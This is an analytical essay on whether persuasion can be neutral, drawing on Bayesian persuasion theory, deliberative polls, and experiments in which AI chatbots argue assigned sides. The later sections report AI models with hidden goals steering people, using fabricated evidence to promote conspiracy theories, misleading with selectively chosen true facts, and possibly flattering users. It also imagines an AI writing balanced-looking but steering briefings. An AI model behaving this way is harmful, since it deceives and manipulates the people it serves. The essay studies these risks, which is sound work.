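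The judge is right 70 times out of 100 with or without the investigation, but her mistakes change from 30 guilty people acquitted to 30 innocent people convicted. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, generalize this to an AI that knows the answers to several yes-or-no questions and wants a person to guess "yes" as often as possible. When the questions are independent, the person gets no more right than by guessing from prior knowledge. When the questions are related, the AI's best strategy may reveal something useful, but the person's expected score is at most 1.5 times what it would be without the AI. The best example Yachbes and Tardos construct, with six questions, raises the score by about 26%.

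Real people behave somewhat like this judge. Wu and Ye tested the model in a laboratory in *Competition in Persuasion* and found that a single persuader did use a noisy investigation and that the people who received its results followed the suggestions.

The trial is therefore independent of order but not free from steering, two of the four meanings of "neutral", even though nobody lies and the judge makes no reasoning errors.

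### Revealing everything

In the model, requiring the most informative investigation available removes the prosecutor's influence, because it leaves the prosecutor no choices to make. The judge convicts the 30 guilty defendants and nobody else. These verdicts under full information are a neutral baseline, to which the prosecutor's influence adds 30 wrongful convictions. Philosophers have also proposed full information as a standard for real people's wants.

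But the judge in the model can absorb any amount of evidence without effort. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) model a decision-maker for whom paying attention takes effort, and an adviser who wants only good decisions. They prove that giving full information is always best when the decision involves a single issue, but not always when it involves several. A juror who has to decide both who fired a gun and whether the shot was deliberate may exhaust themselves on 400 pages of ballistics. The adviser would cut some of those pages so that the juror attends to intent. That may well improve the verdict, but someone is again choosing what the juror learns.

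An adviser with worse motives can comply with a disclosure rule and still defeat its purpose. *Attention Manipulation* (2017) describes a firm that must disclose its product's hidden drawbacks and lists them among a great many irrelevant facts. An AI can produce irrelevant facts with almost no effort, so a duty to disclose everything would do little on its own to restrain it.

### Adding an opponent

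Courts use a different remedy and let the other side investigate too. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defense attorney who wants acquittals as much as the prosecutor wants convictions. If only the attorney could investigate, he would investigate nothing and the judge would acquit everyone. When both sides choose investigations, the judge learns the truth about every defendant in the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side would change on its own).

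After the prosecutor's investigation, the judge convicts all 60 flagged defendants. The defense can then order a further test that separates the innocent from the guilty, so that the 30 innocent ones are acquitted. If the evidence had instead left a group of defendants each with a 20% chance of being guilty, the judge would acquit them all, and the prosecutor would gain from a further test that identified the guilty fifth. Whenever the judge is uncertain, one side wants more investigation, and the other can't undo what it finds.

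This result holds only if the two sides are opposed on everything that the evidence affects. Gentzkow and Kamenica vary the trial so that the defendant is a confessed terrorist and the open question is whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or by torture. Both attorneys want to keep the answer from terrorist organizations, which would use it to train their members. If this concern is strong enough, the judge stays in doubt in some equilibria. At one level of concern, for example, the process can end with her 25% or 75% sure that the confession was legal, because neither side wants to investigate further.

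Both sides must also be able to run any investigation they like for free, including one whose errors match the other side's. Ravindran and Cui find that opposed persuaders whose investigations err independently still usually reveal everything, but that competition can reduce what people learn when only a few kinds of investigation are available. The basic model also assumes that both sides commit at the same moment and that neither randomizes. Li and Norman's *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* (2018) gives examples in which adding a persuader reduces the information revealed when the persuaders take turns or randomize. Their later *Sequential persuasion* (2021) proves that taking turns, as lawyers do, never reveals more than moving simultaneously. In Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment, however, two competing persuaders who took turns still revealed more in total than a single persuader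 did.

Companies competing for customers are less directly opposed than lawyers, since each mostly gives out information about its own product. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that under those conditions each company reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but reveals everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply the idea to AI advisers that each have somewhat wrong aims. They imagine a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each of which aims for good treatment but also favors the drugs of the company behind it. These biases cancel out, so the average of the AIs' aims is the doctor's own aim. If some weighted average of the advisers' aims matches the user's, and a perfectly aligned AI could have led the user to the best action, the user does as well in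 every equilibrium with the misaligned advisers as with the aligned one. The condition fails if the advisers share a bias. For example, if every company wants people to spend more time with its AI, no weighting removes that aim. The model also assumes that the user understands how each adviser behaves and reasons correctly about what it says. This is a strong assumption about real people, and researchers have to find out by experiment how they respond to opposed AI advisers. *Attention Manipulation* shows that suppliers competing for attention can also overload consumers and leave them knowing less.

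### When the judge's values can change

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot change what the judge cares about. Her threshold for conviction is 50% because she regards convicting an innocent person and freeing a guilty one as equally bad. Suppose the prosecutor spends a month telling her true stories about the victims of people whom courts wrongly released, until she thinks freeing a guilty person is three times as bad. Her threshold falls to 25%. Since 30% of defendants are guilty, she now convicts everyone without any investigation.

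Full information would still protect the defendants, because a judge who knows who is guilty does not need a threshold. But full information does not settle many other decisions. A tenant who knows everything about two flats still has to decide how much a quiet street matters compared with a sunny kitchen. In the trial, competition pushes the two sides toward a true answer because a further test can always settle whether a defendant is guilty. Competition does not have this effect on two advisers who argue for opposite flats, because no test can settle how much sunlight should matter to a tenant who has not yet formed a view.

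One could treat the tenant's tastes as unknown facts that the tenant can discover. Kamenica and Gentzkow do something like this when they apply their model to sellers who offer free trials, from which buyers learn whether a product suits them. A week in the sunny flat could inform the tenant in the same way, if the tenant already had a taste for sunlight. But if the week creates the taste, whoever arranged it has changed what the tenant wants, and the model no longer applies.

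## Deliberative polls: a procedure designed to be balanced

The number of refugees a country should admit, like the tenant's choice between two flats, depends on values as well as facts, so no further test can settle it. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll for such questions. In it, a random sample of the public receives balanced information, discusses the question and answers a confidential survey. He began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026).

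### What each step is for

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure, in which organizers survey a random sample before showing its members any materials. Random selection keeps campaigners from filling the room with supporters, although people can still refuse to come. *Mini-Publics, Lack of Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* gives the example of the G1000, a Belgian forum that only 3% of those invited agreed to attend.

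Before this first survey, an advisory committee whose members disagree about the subject checks the briefing materials for accuracy and balance. Each side can therefore object to what the other wants people to read, whereas the prosecutor in the earlier example could choose any investigation he liked.

The organizers randomly assign participants to small groups, which usually meet over a long weekend. Allies can't arrange to sit together, and nobody can pick a group's members to suit a purpose, as the administrator did with the subcommittees in Plott and Merlob's experiment. Moderators work through the arguments on both sides and ask for others, and they are trained not to reveal their own views. Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. This gives participants some control over what they learn and lets rival experts challenge each other's claims.

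At the end, participants confidentially answer the original questionnaire again. They don't have to reach a consensus or vote publicly, which reduces the pressure to conform. They rate each proposal separately, so there is no sequence of votes for a chair to arrange.

Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without attending the event. This separates the effect of the event from the effect of news between the surveys, but it doesn't remove any steering within the event. If the briefing were slanted, the control group would help show that the event had changed opinions, but not that the slant was the reason.

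### America in One Room

In September 2019, Fishkin's team brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for four days and compared them with a control group of 844. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The organizers took these subjects largely from a survey of what the public wanted the presidential candidates to talk about. Sessions lasted 90 minutes and alternated between discussions in groups of about 13 people and panels of experts. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

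Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. On these, at least 15% of each party began at 0 or 10, with Republicans and Democrats at opposite ends. The parties' average ratings moved closer on 22 of the 26, while the control group changed very little. Some of the shifts were very large:

| Proposal | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor |
|---|---|---|
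| Continue protecting people whose parents brought them to the US illegally as children (DACA) | 36% to 61% | 89% to 95% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 23% to 62% | 66% to 88% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond ("baby bonds") | 15% to 5% | 62% to 21% |

The parties sometimes moved closer even though one of them became less moderate. On four of the five immigration proposals among the 26, Democrats moved further toward their own end of the scale, but the gap narrowed because Republicans moved more in the same direction. For example, Republican support for taking fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%.

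People who started at 0 or 10 moved inward on all 26 proposals. Some of that would have happened anyway, since they could not move further out. The comparison with the control group is better evidence, because its most extreme members faced the same limit, and the difference between the groups was also significant on all 26. The parties also warmed to each other. Each had rated the other at about 20 on a warmth scale from 0 to 100, and the ratings rose by 13 or 14 points.

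Fishkin and colleagues report that some effects of the deliberation faded, while others, including a difference in how people intended to vote, lasted more than a year. PolicyEd (2022), in teaching material about the experiment, describes participants as ultimately returning to their old views. Anyone who wants to use considered opinion as a baseline then has to choose between two sets of views. Participants formed the first under better conditions, during the event, and held the second after a year at home with their usual news and friends, when they had had more time to consider the issues.

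### Why some groups become more extreme

Discussion can also drive people apart. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They talked with people from their own city, either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

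Sunstein attributes this effect, known as group polarization, partly to members hearing more arguments for the side they already favor. Suppose six people lean toward a carbon tax. Each arrives with two arguments for it that the others haven't heard, and all six know the same argument against it. Everyone leaves with twelve arguments for the tax and one against. They have good reason to feel more confident, and nobody has misled them, but their conclusion depended on who was in the group. Sunstein also argues that people compare themselves with the group and adjust their views to fit in.

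In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues, including Fishkin, looked for such effects in 21 deliberative polls. They measured three things across 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, scoring attitudes from 0 to 1.

- Homogenization is a fall in the spread of opinion within a group. The standard deviation fell by 0.013 on average.
- Polarization is movement of the group's average toward whichever end of the scale was nearer at the start. Groups did this only 45% of the time, and on average they moved 0.022 the other way.
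- Domination is movement toward the views that the group's male, better-educated or richer members held at the start. The average ranged from −0.015 to 0.008, depending on which advantage they considered.

These numbers are tiny even though opinions did move, with the average group's mean shifting by 0.092 on an issue. The result on domination agrees with the work of Alice Siu, of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, who argues that unequal skill and status do not lead to unequal influence when the discussion has enough structure.

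The clearest difference from Colorado is that random assignment would have mixed people from Boulder with people from Colorado Springs. The briefing would also have supplied arguments that no one in a group happened to know. Luskin and colleagues add that, unlike in many other designs, participants don't have to make a collective decision, and moderators discourage them from announcing which policy they favor. Both features should make it easier to hold an unpopular view, though Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on how much each one matters.

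Their measures would also miss one important kind of steering. They calculate polarization as

P = (average after − average before) × S,

where S is 1 if the group began above the midpoint and −1 if it began below. Suppose slanted briefings pushed every group 0.1 toward the answers their writers preferred. If those answers lay on the group's own side half the time, the push would count as polarization in half the cases and as moderation in the rest, and the average would be zero. The spread within each group wouldn't change either. The study is therefore good evidence that the participants did not distort one another's views in these three ways, but weak evidence about the organizers.

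Luskin and colleagues reason that such discussion should bring people closer to their "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. They say that nobody can observe these attitudes and simply assume that each person has them. Using deliberation as a neutral baseline would require evidence for that assumption.

Other work offers some evidence that participants respond to reasons. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) finds that opinion change after deliberation is related to which well-reasoned arguments people take up, and that standard measures of polarization may miss the resulting patterns.

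### Who decides what counts as balance

Someone still chooses the proposals, the experts and the members of the committee that checks the briefing. A committee drawn from two parties can make sure that each gets a fair hearing, but it has less reason to include a position that neither party holds. It is also unclear what balance requires when one side has much better evidence. Giving both sides equal space makes the weaker case look stronger than it is, but someone has to judge the evidence before space can be divided in proportion to it.

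The organizers reply that they spread these choices among people who disagree. The proposals in Dallas came from candidates and policy makers of both parties, experts with opposing views checked the briefings, and the groups could add arguments and send questions to neutral fact checkers. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Opinions also shifted in both political directions. Opinions on immigration moved left, but Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%.

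That answers the charge of a simple partisan slant, though a briefing can lean one way on immigration and the other way on public spending. Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that, despite their efforts at balance, participants became markedly more sympathetic to immigrants and refugees. This doesn't prove bias, because a fair hearing should move people who have heard mostly one side of an argument toward the other. But a slanted hearing could produce the same result. Marina Lindell notes that people who know less about a subject tend to change their opinions more. This also fits both explanations, because those people have the most to learn and depend most on whoever teaches them.

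Repeating the poll can help separate the two. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025) reports that 175 Pennsylvania voters deliberated for a weekend in Philadelphia in June 2025, with 502 in a control group. Several proposals closely resembled those used in Dallas in 2019, and most of the changes in opinion went in the same direction as before. Support for more low-skilled visas doubled from 25% to 50%, with gains in both parties, as in Dallas. Republican support for protecting the DACA group rose from 18% to 38%. Baby bonds lost support in both parties.

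The two polls' final results differed more than the directions in which opinions moved. Before deliberating, 62% of Democrats in Dallas and 57% in Pennsylvania favored baby bonds. Afterward, 21% and 50% did, so the gap grew from 5 points to 29. On refugees, both parties had moved substantially in 2019, but the share of the Pennsylvania sample in favor of taking fewer stayed at about 43%. The polls differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. They were held six years apart, one sampled a state's voters and the other the nation's, the 2025 party figures include people who only lean toward a party, and the Pennsylvania proposal had the state pay for the bonds. Still, similar starting opinions and the same general procedure do not guarantee similar conclusions.

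Juries provide less encouraging evidence. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied over 500 mock juries with more than 3,000 members. Juries systematically awarded more than their median member had favored before the discussion. The researchers attribute this to arguments for a higher award being more persuasive than arguments for a lower one, an advantage that equal speaking time would not remove. The study also found that deliberation made the already erratic awards even less predictable. Juries have to agree on one figure, so these results may be a poor guide to deliberative polls, where participants answer confidentially. They do show that deliberation need not bring separate groups closer together.

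A direct test of whether the briefing affects the result would give similar samples briefings written independently by two committees. Giving two samples the same briefing instead tests whether the result depends on who attends. The design of an October 2025 poll on AI regulation could be used for this second test. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes separate groups of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, each with its own control group.

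The choice of briefing matters more when a sponsor has a stake in the answer. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed how companies should develop and deploy AI agents, in a forum involving Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as user approval before an agent completes an action. That answer is sensible, and it also suits companies that sell agents. Academics and nonprofit groups vetted the briefing materials, and confidence in the result depends heavily on how well they did so.

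### AI mediators and moderators

An AI system can do some of the organizers' work. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants on a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Group members wrote their opinions on a political or social question, and the AI drafted a statement they might all endorse. They criticized the draft, and the AI revised it.

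Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Their own views often moved closer together afterward, but Tessler and colleagues did not find this when people only shared their opinions. They emphasize that the AI's statements also gave prominent space to dissenting views and did not just repeat what the majority thought.

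The problem is that Tessler and colleagues trained the system to maximize the group's approval ratings, the kind of target warned about in the example of the tenant and the two flats. A statement can earn approval by expressing a view people already share or by changing how they see the question until they share it, and the convergence looks the same either way. The AI had no reason to prefer one policy over another, but it was trained to produce agreement, an aim that deliberative polls deliberately avoid. Agreement is useful when a neighborhood has to settle on one plan for a park, but aiming for it introduces a bias when the goal is to find out what each resident would think after reflection.

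Later commentary has been cautious. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that relatively little empirical work has tested how well language models perform such tasks, despite much speculation and many demonstrations. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experiments as statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation.

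A moderator does less than a mediator, since it runs the discussion without writing the conclusion. Fishkin and colleagues describe an automated moderator that lets large numbers of small groups meet by video, and the November 2025 forum used an AI-assisted platform from Stanford. Automation removes the risk that a human moderator will hint at an opinion, but it could introduce the same bias into every group. In a poll of 526 people in groups of 13, if the roughly 40 human moderators had different leanings, these would partly cancel out. The leaning of a single AI moderator would not, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

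### How far the procedure is neutral

A deliberative poll does not try to avoid influencing participants, since its purpose is to find out what people think after they have learned something. It does better at winning their approval. In Pennsylvania, 97% called the event valuable, and 93% thought the groups had covered the important aspects of the issues. But Plott and Merlob's experiment showed that approval is weak evidence that nobody steered the result. Participants also can't easily notice when an argument has been left out.

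Above all, the procedure makes it hard for any single participant, moderator, expert or faction to steer the outcome. It protects less well against whoever writes the briefing, and there it relies on a committee to recognize a slant. Human opponents are fairly good at this because they know each other's usual tricks. But an AI that could predict how readers would respond to each true sentence might write a briefing that both sides accept and that still moves most people in a chosen direction.

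Deliberative polls can be only partly independent of arbitrary choices. Using many random groups reduces the effect of who sits with whom, but the organizers still have to choose one set of proposals and one account of the arguments. Until they compare independently written briefings on the same question, nobody can say how much of a shift like the one on baby bonds was due to the proposal's merits and how much to the organizers' presentation.

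## AI systems that supply the arguments: the persuasion experiments

In a deliberative poll, a committee vets the facts and arguments that people hear, but no committee vets what a chatbot tells someone. The rule for AI mentioned earlier is meant to compensate by permitting evidence and reasoned argument and forbidding the exploitation of psychological weaknesses. If that were enough to make a conversation neutral, people's conclusions would depend on the evidence, not on which side the chatbot was told to take. Researchers can test this by assigning an AI a side and measuring people's opinions before and after they talk to it.

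### What moves political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest such tests, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

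The researchers also assigned the models different strategies at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than with any other strategy. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's experiences.

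| Change to the AI | Extra movement in opinion |
|---|---|
| Information about the participant | 0.4 points |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the first model wrote at least 12 replies, and the second picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This is a small version of the search for effective messages described earlier. Even with so few drafts, this method made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, about 0.6 points.

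The successful methods all produced more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more movement in opinion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in that movement between set-ups.

The methods that persuaded most also tended to produce more errors, although fact-checking rated 81% of the 466,769 claims accurate overall. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods they found would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. With that combination, the AI made 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

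The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, its accuracy fell and it became no more persuasive. Across the whole study, inaccurate claims added nothing once the total number of claims was taken into account. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (August 2026) supports this reading. Its chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the earlier study, 95.7% of them passed the accuracy threshold, and people still changed their minds.

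Confining a chatbot to facts therefore doesn't make it neutral, since facts were the most effective way to move people toward a position someone else had picked. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. But these results don't show that all presentations are equally good. The control group did not get a balanced briefing, so we can't tell from the experiment whether participants ended up closer to the opinion they would have formed after one, or further from it.

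Some evidence also suggests that one presentation can be better than another. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduces its influence. A person who knows that someone selected the facts for a purpose has good reason to discount them, as the judge did with the prosecutor's report. Disclosure gives people information relevant to their decision, so a procedure that includes it has an advantage over one that omits it, regardless of how opinions then change.

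### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Unlike most political issues, conspiracy theories usually have an agreed answer against which to check people's conclusions. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in such theories. Costello, Rabb and colleagues later applied the approach to theories that were still developing, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). The AI in the 2024 conversations argued only against the theories, so the result doesn't show that open argument favors the truth.

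Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had the AI argue both ways. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for the theory or against it, at random. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. The first three experiments used GPT-4o:

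| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, with an instruction to argue accurately | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

Without the accuracy instruction, the AI was about as good at spreading the theories as at countering them. Participants did not seem to notice anything wrong. They rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against, and their trust in AI rose more after the misleading conversations. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behavior. Fabricated evidence raised this to 99%, and a corrective conversation then lowered it to 10%.

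Truth had some advantages that don't show in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing against the theories also had much more effect on what people said they would post on social media. Corrections worked too. After a second conversation rebutted the false claims, people whom the AI had misled ended up 5.8 points below their starting belief. Belief fell further, by 12.1 points, among people who heard only the case against. Hearing the false case first may have had some lasting effect, but the comparison is loose because the two groups had different conversations.

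The accuracy instruction cut the AI's success in promoting the theories by about two thirds and barely affected its success in countering them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the AI didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began setting out accurate facts. When it did comply, it had only 64% of the standard version's effect. Training can have a similar result without such an instruction. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points in the conversations where it was told to promote them. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

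The remaining 4.6 points are a problem for any rule that checks statements one at a time. Costello and colleagues attribute them to paltering, misleading someone with true statements. The AI could stress suggestive facts and leave out context, as the flat-hunting AI did.

These experiments seem to conflict with the political ones, in which lying did not make the AI more persuasive. A likely explanation is that both sides of most political disputes have many true facts to cite, while someone arguing that the government sprays mind-altering chemicals has few. If so, an accuracy rule favors the true side on questions that evidence can settle. On rent control or the voting age, both sides can easily follow the rule, and the chatbot's instructions still determine which case a person hears.

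### Whether manipulative tactics work better

If facts persuade this well, an AI may have little need to manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies this with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. It measures the process of manipulation separately from its outcome. The process measure is how often an AI uses any of eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. To measure the outcome, the researchers record whether people change their beliefs and whether they then act, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

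Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. Two groups discussed their question with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one answer. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with one of these groups. With the other, they gave no such instruction and told it not to deceive people or invent information. A third group read information cards.

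The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people's policy views or actions. In finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening a belief that people already leaned toward, but no better at reversing beliefs or getting people to stake money on them. In health, it reversed more beliefs than the other version.

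Appeals to fear and guilt may have backfired. They were associated with less change, while maligning other groups and sowing doubt about people's surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear or guilt because a participant was already resisting. Results in India also differed from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The information cards were one-sided too, so they were not a neutral baseline. The study shows that an AI with a hidden goal often moved people further than the cards did. But no group received a balanced account, so the study cannot show how far the AI or the cards moved people from the view they would have formed after reading one.

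*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between tactics and effects in 1,035 conversations about everyday problems such as loneliness and investing. In many of these, the AI had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as making the user more dependent on it, or beneficial. The researchers scored the conversations using several existing methods for detecting manipulation and deception, and nearly all of the scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. A general rating of persuasiveness did best, with a correlation of only 0.14 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

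Defining manipulation by its tactics would therefore forbid different conversations than defining it by its effects. An AI might avoid all eight of DeepMind's tactics and still move people's views on policy about as far as one that used them. But a rule against changing people's minds would also stop an AI from telling a smoker about the risk of lung cancer.

The same data show roughly how well an AI can predict its influence on a particular person. When Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict each person's final belief from the conversation, its predictions were off by 14 points on average, and knowing the person's demographics and personality scores barely helped. That fits the small gain from personalization in the political experiments. These models fell far short of the AI imagined earlier, which could foresee one person's reactions. But they are old by current standards and had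 only a questionnaire and a short chat to work from, so they are a poor guide to what a newer model could do after years of conversation.

### Chatbots with no side to argue

Most chatbots that people consult are not instructed to persuade them. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six such models and rated proposals from a set of 65 used in earlier deliberative polls. A control group talked about travel instead. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Their average changes tended to go in the same direction as those in the deliberative polls, while the control group showed no such pattern.

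Hewitt and colleagues treat this resemblance as an initial reason to think that the influence is benign. They argue that people who disagree about a policy can still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to form a view of it. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by an average of 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the chatbots left it about the same. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that chatbots are more likely than political opponents to tell users what they want to hear.

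The six models also had very similar effects. This suggests that no one company's chatbot is pushing its users in an unusual direction, but models that shared a slant would produce the same result.

The researchers concede that no process is free of bias, including deliberative polls, and they do not propose training AI systems to match the polls. Their caution seems right, because a system could learn to reproduce the average shift on each proposal without giving anyone the reasons that changed the participants' minds.

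### One adviser or two

In theory, fully opposed persuaders reveal the truth to a judge who reasons perfectly. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested opposed persuaders with real people. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, and asked them whether specific claims about the disease were true. The correct answers were taken from scientific papers. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds. In others, one copy argued for a randomly chosen side. Judges could question the AI in both kinds of session.

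| Advisers | Judges correct before | Judges correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two, opposed | 63% | 70% |
| One, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| One, all sessions | 61% | 60% |

The two middle rows combine results that Rahman and colleagues list separately for judges who began by agreeing or disagreeing with the adviser. With a single adviser, a judge's accuracy depended heavily on whether the adviser argued for the truth, and the good and bad effects roughly canceled out. Adding an opposing adviser limited the harm from one who argued for the wrong answer, but judges did worse with two advisers than with one who argued for the truth. Someone who already knows which adviser is reliable is better off without a debate, but people rarely know that.

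Debate clearly helped judges with mainstream views, who were right 71% of the time after debates and 56% after hearing one adviser. For skeptical judges the figures were 69% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. After a debate, 30% of judgments were still wrong, so hearing opposed advisers did not reliably lead judges to the right answer.

An earlier experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), found no benefit from AI debate. Judges answering questions about a story were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after hearing one human adviser. With AI, they were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after hearing one adviser. This was partly because the AI models of the time were bad at arguing for wrong answers, so an opponent had little to correct when a single AI was dishonest. By June 2026, AI models had become more persuasive than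 expert humans in text conversations, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

The case for debate also assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on questions in subjects such as physics and probability. Human advisers changed people's answers 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 changed them 78% and 63% of the time, respectively, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment was too small to establish that the truth helps an AI less than it helps a person, but people accepted GPT-5's false answers about as often as they accepted true ones from human advisers.

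### Questions without an answer key

Rahman and colleagues could count a change of mind as an improvement because they knew which claims were true. If two AI advisers debate how many refugees a country should admit, each can still expose the other's false figures and mention what the other left out, and listeners no longer depend on whichever single adviser they happened to get. People can recognize these as improvements without agreeing on a policy.

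But no one can check whether the listeners' final answers are correct. If most listeners move toward admitting more refugees, that side may have had better reasons, a more skillful adviser, or arguments that are easier to make vivid, like those for higher awards in the mock juries. The shift in opinion would look the same in each case. Researchers could detect a difference in skill by swapping the two models between the sides and seeing whether the result changes, but the swap would not establish how much weight a refugee's safety deserves against the cost of housing.

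Without an answer key, it is also harder to learn whom to trust. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, students discussed five questions with an AI that was either right about all of the first four or wrong about all of them. On the fifth, the AI always argued for a wrong answer, and the researchers chose a question that the student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Among students who were told the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had been right changed 67% of answers on the fifth question, and the AI that had been wrong changed 21%. Among students who got no feedback, the AI that had been right changed 38% and the one that had been wrong changed 48%, a difference that was not significant. People never get such feedback on moral questions, so they could take bad advice for years without finding out.

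Someone also has to decide which side the AI takes with each person. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people argued with a chatbot about politics. Those who defended their own opinion against the chatbot became less polarized than people who wrote an essay alone. Others had to argue against their own opinion while the chatbot defended it, and its eloquent defense seems to have discouraged them from reconsidering. Both arrangements showed each person both sides, and either could use only true statements and valid arguments.

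## Manipulation as defined in EU law and AI companies' rules

An AI can determine which conclusion people reach using only true statements and valid arguments, so a rule against manipulation has to forbid something other than falsehood. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what such a rule should forbid, and EU law and AI companies' rules resemble them.

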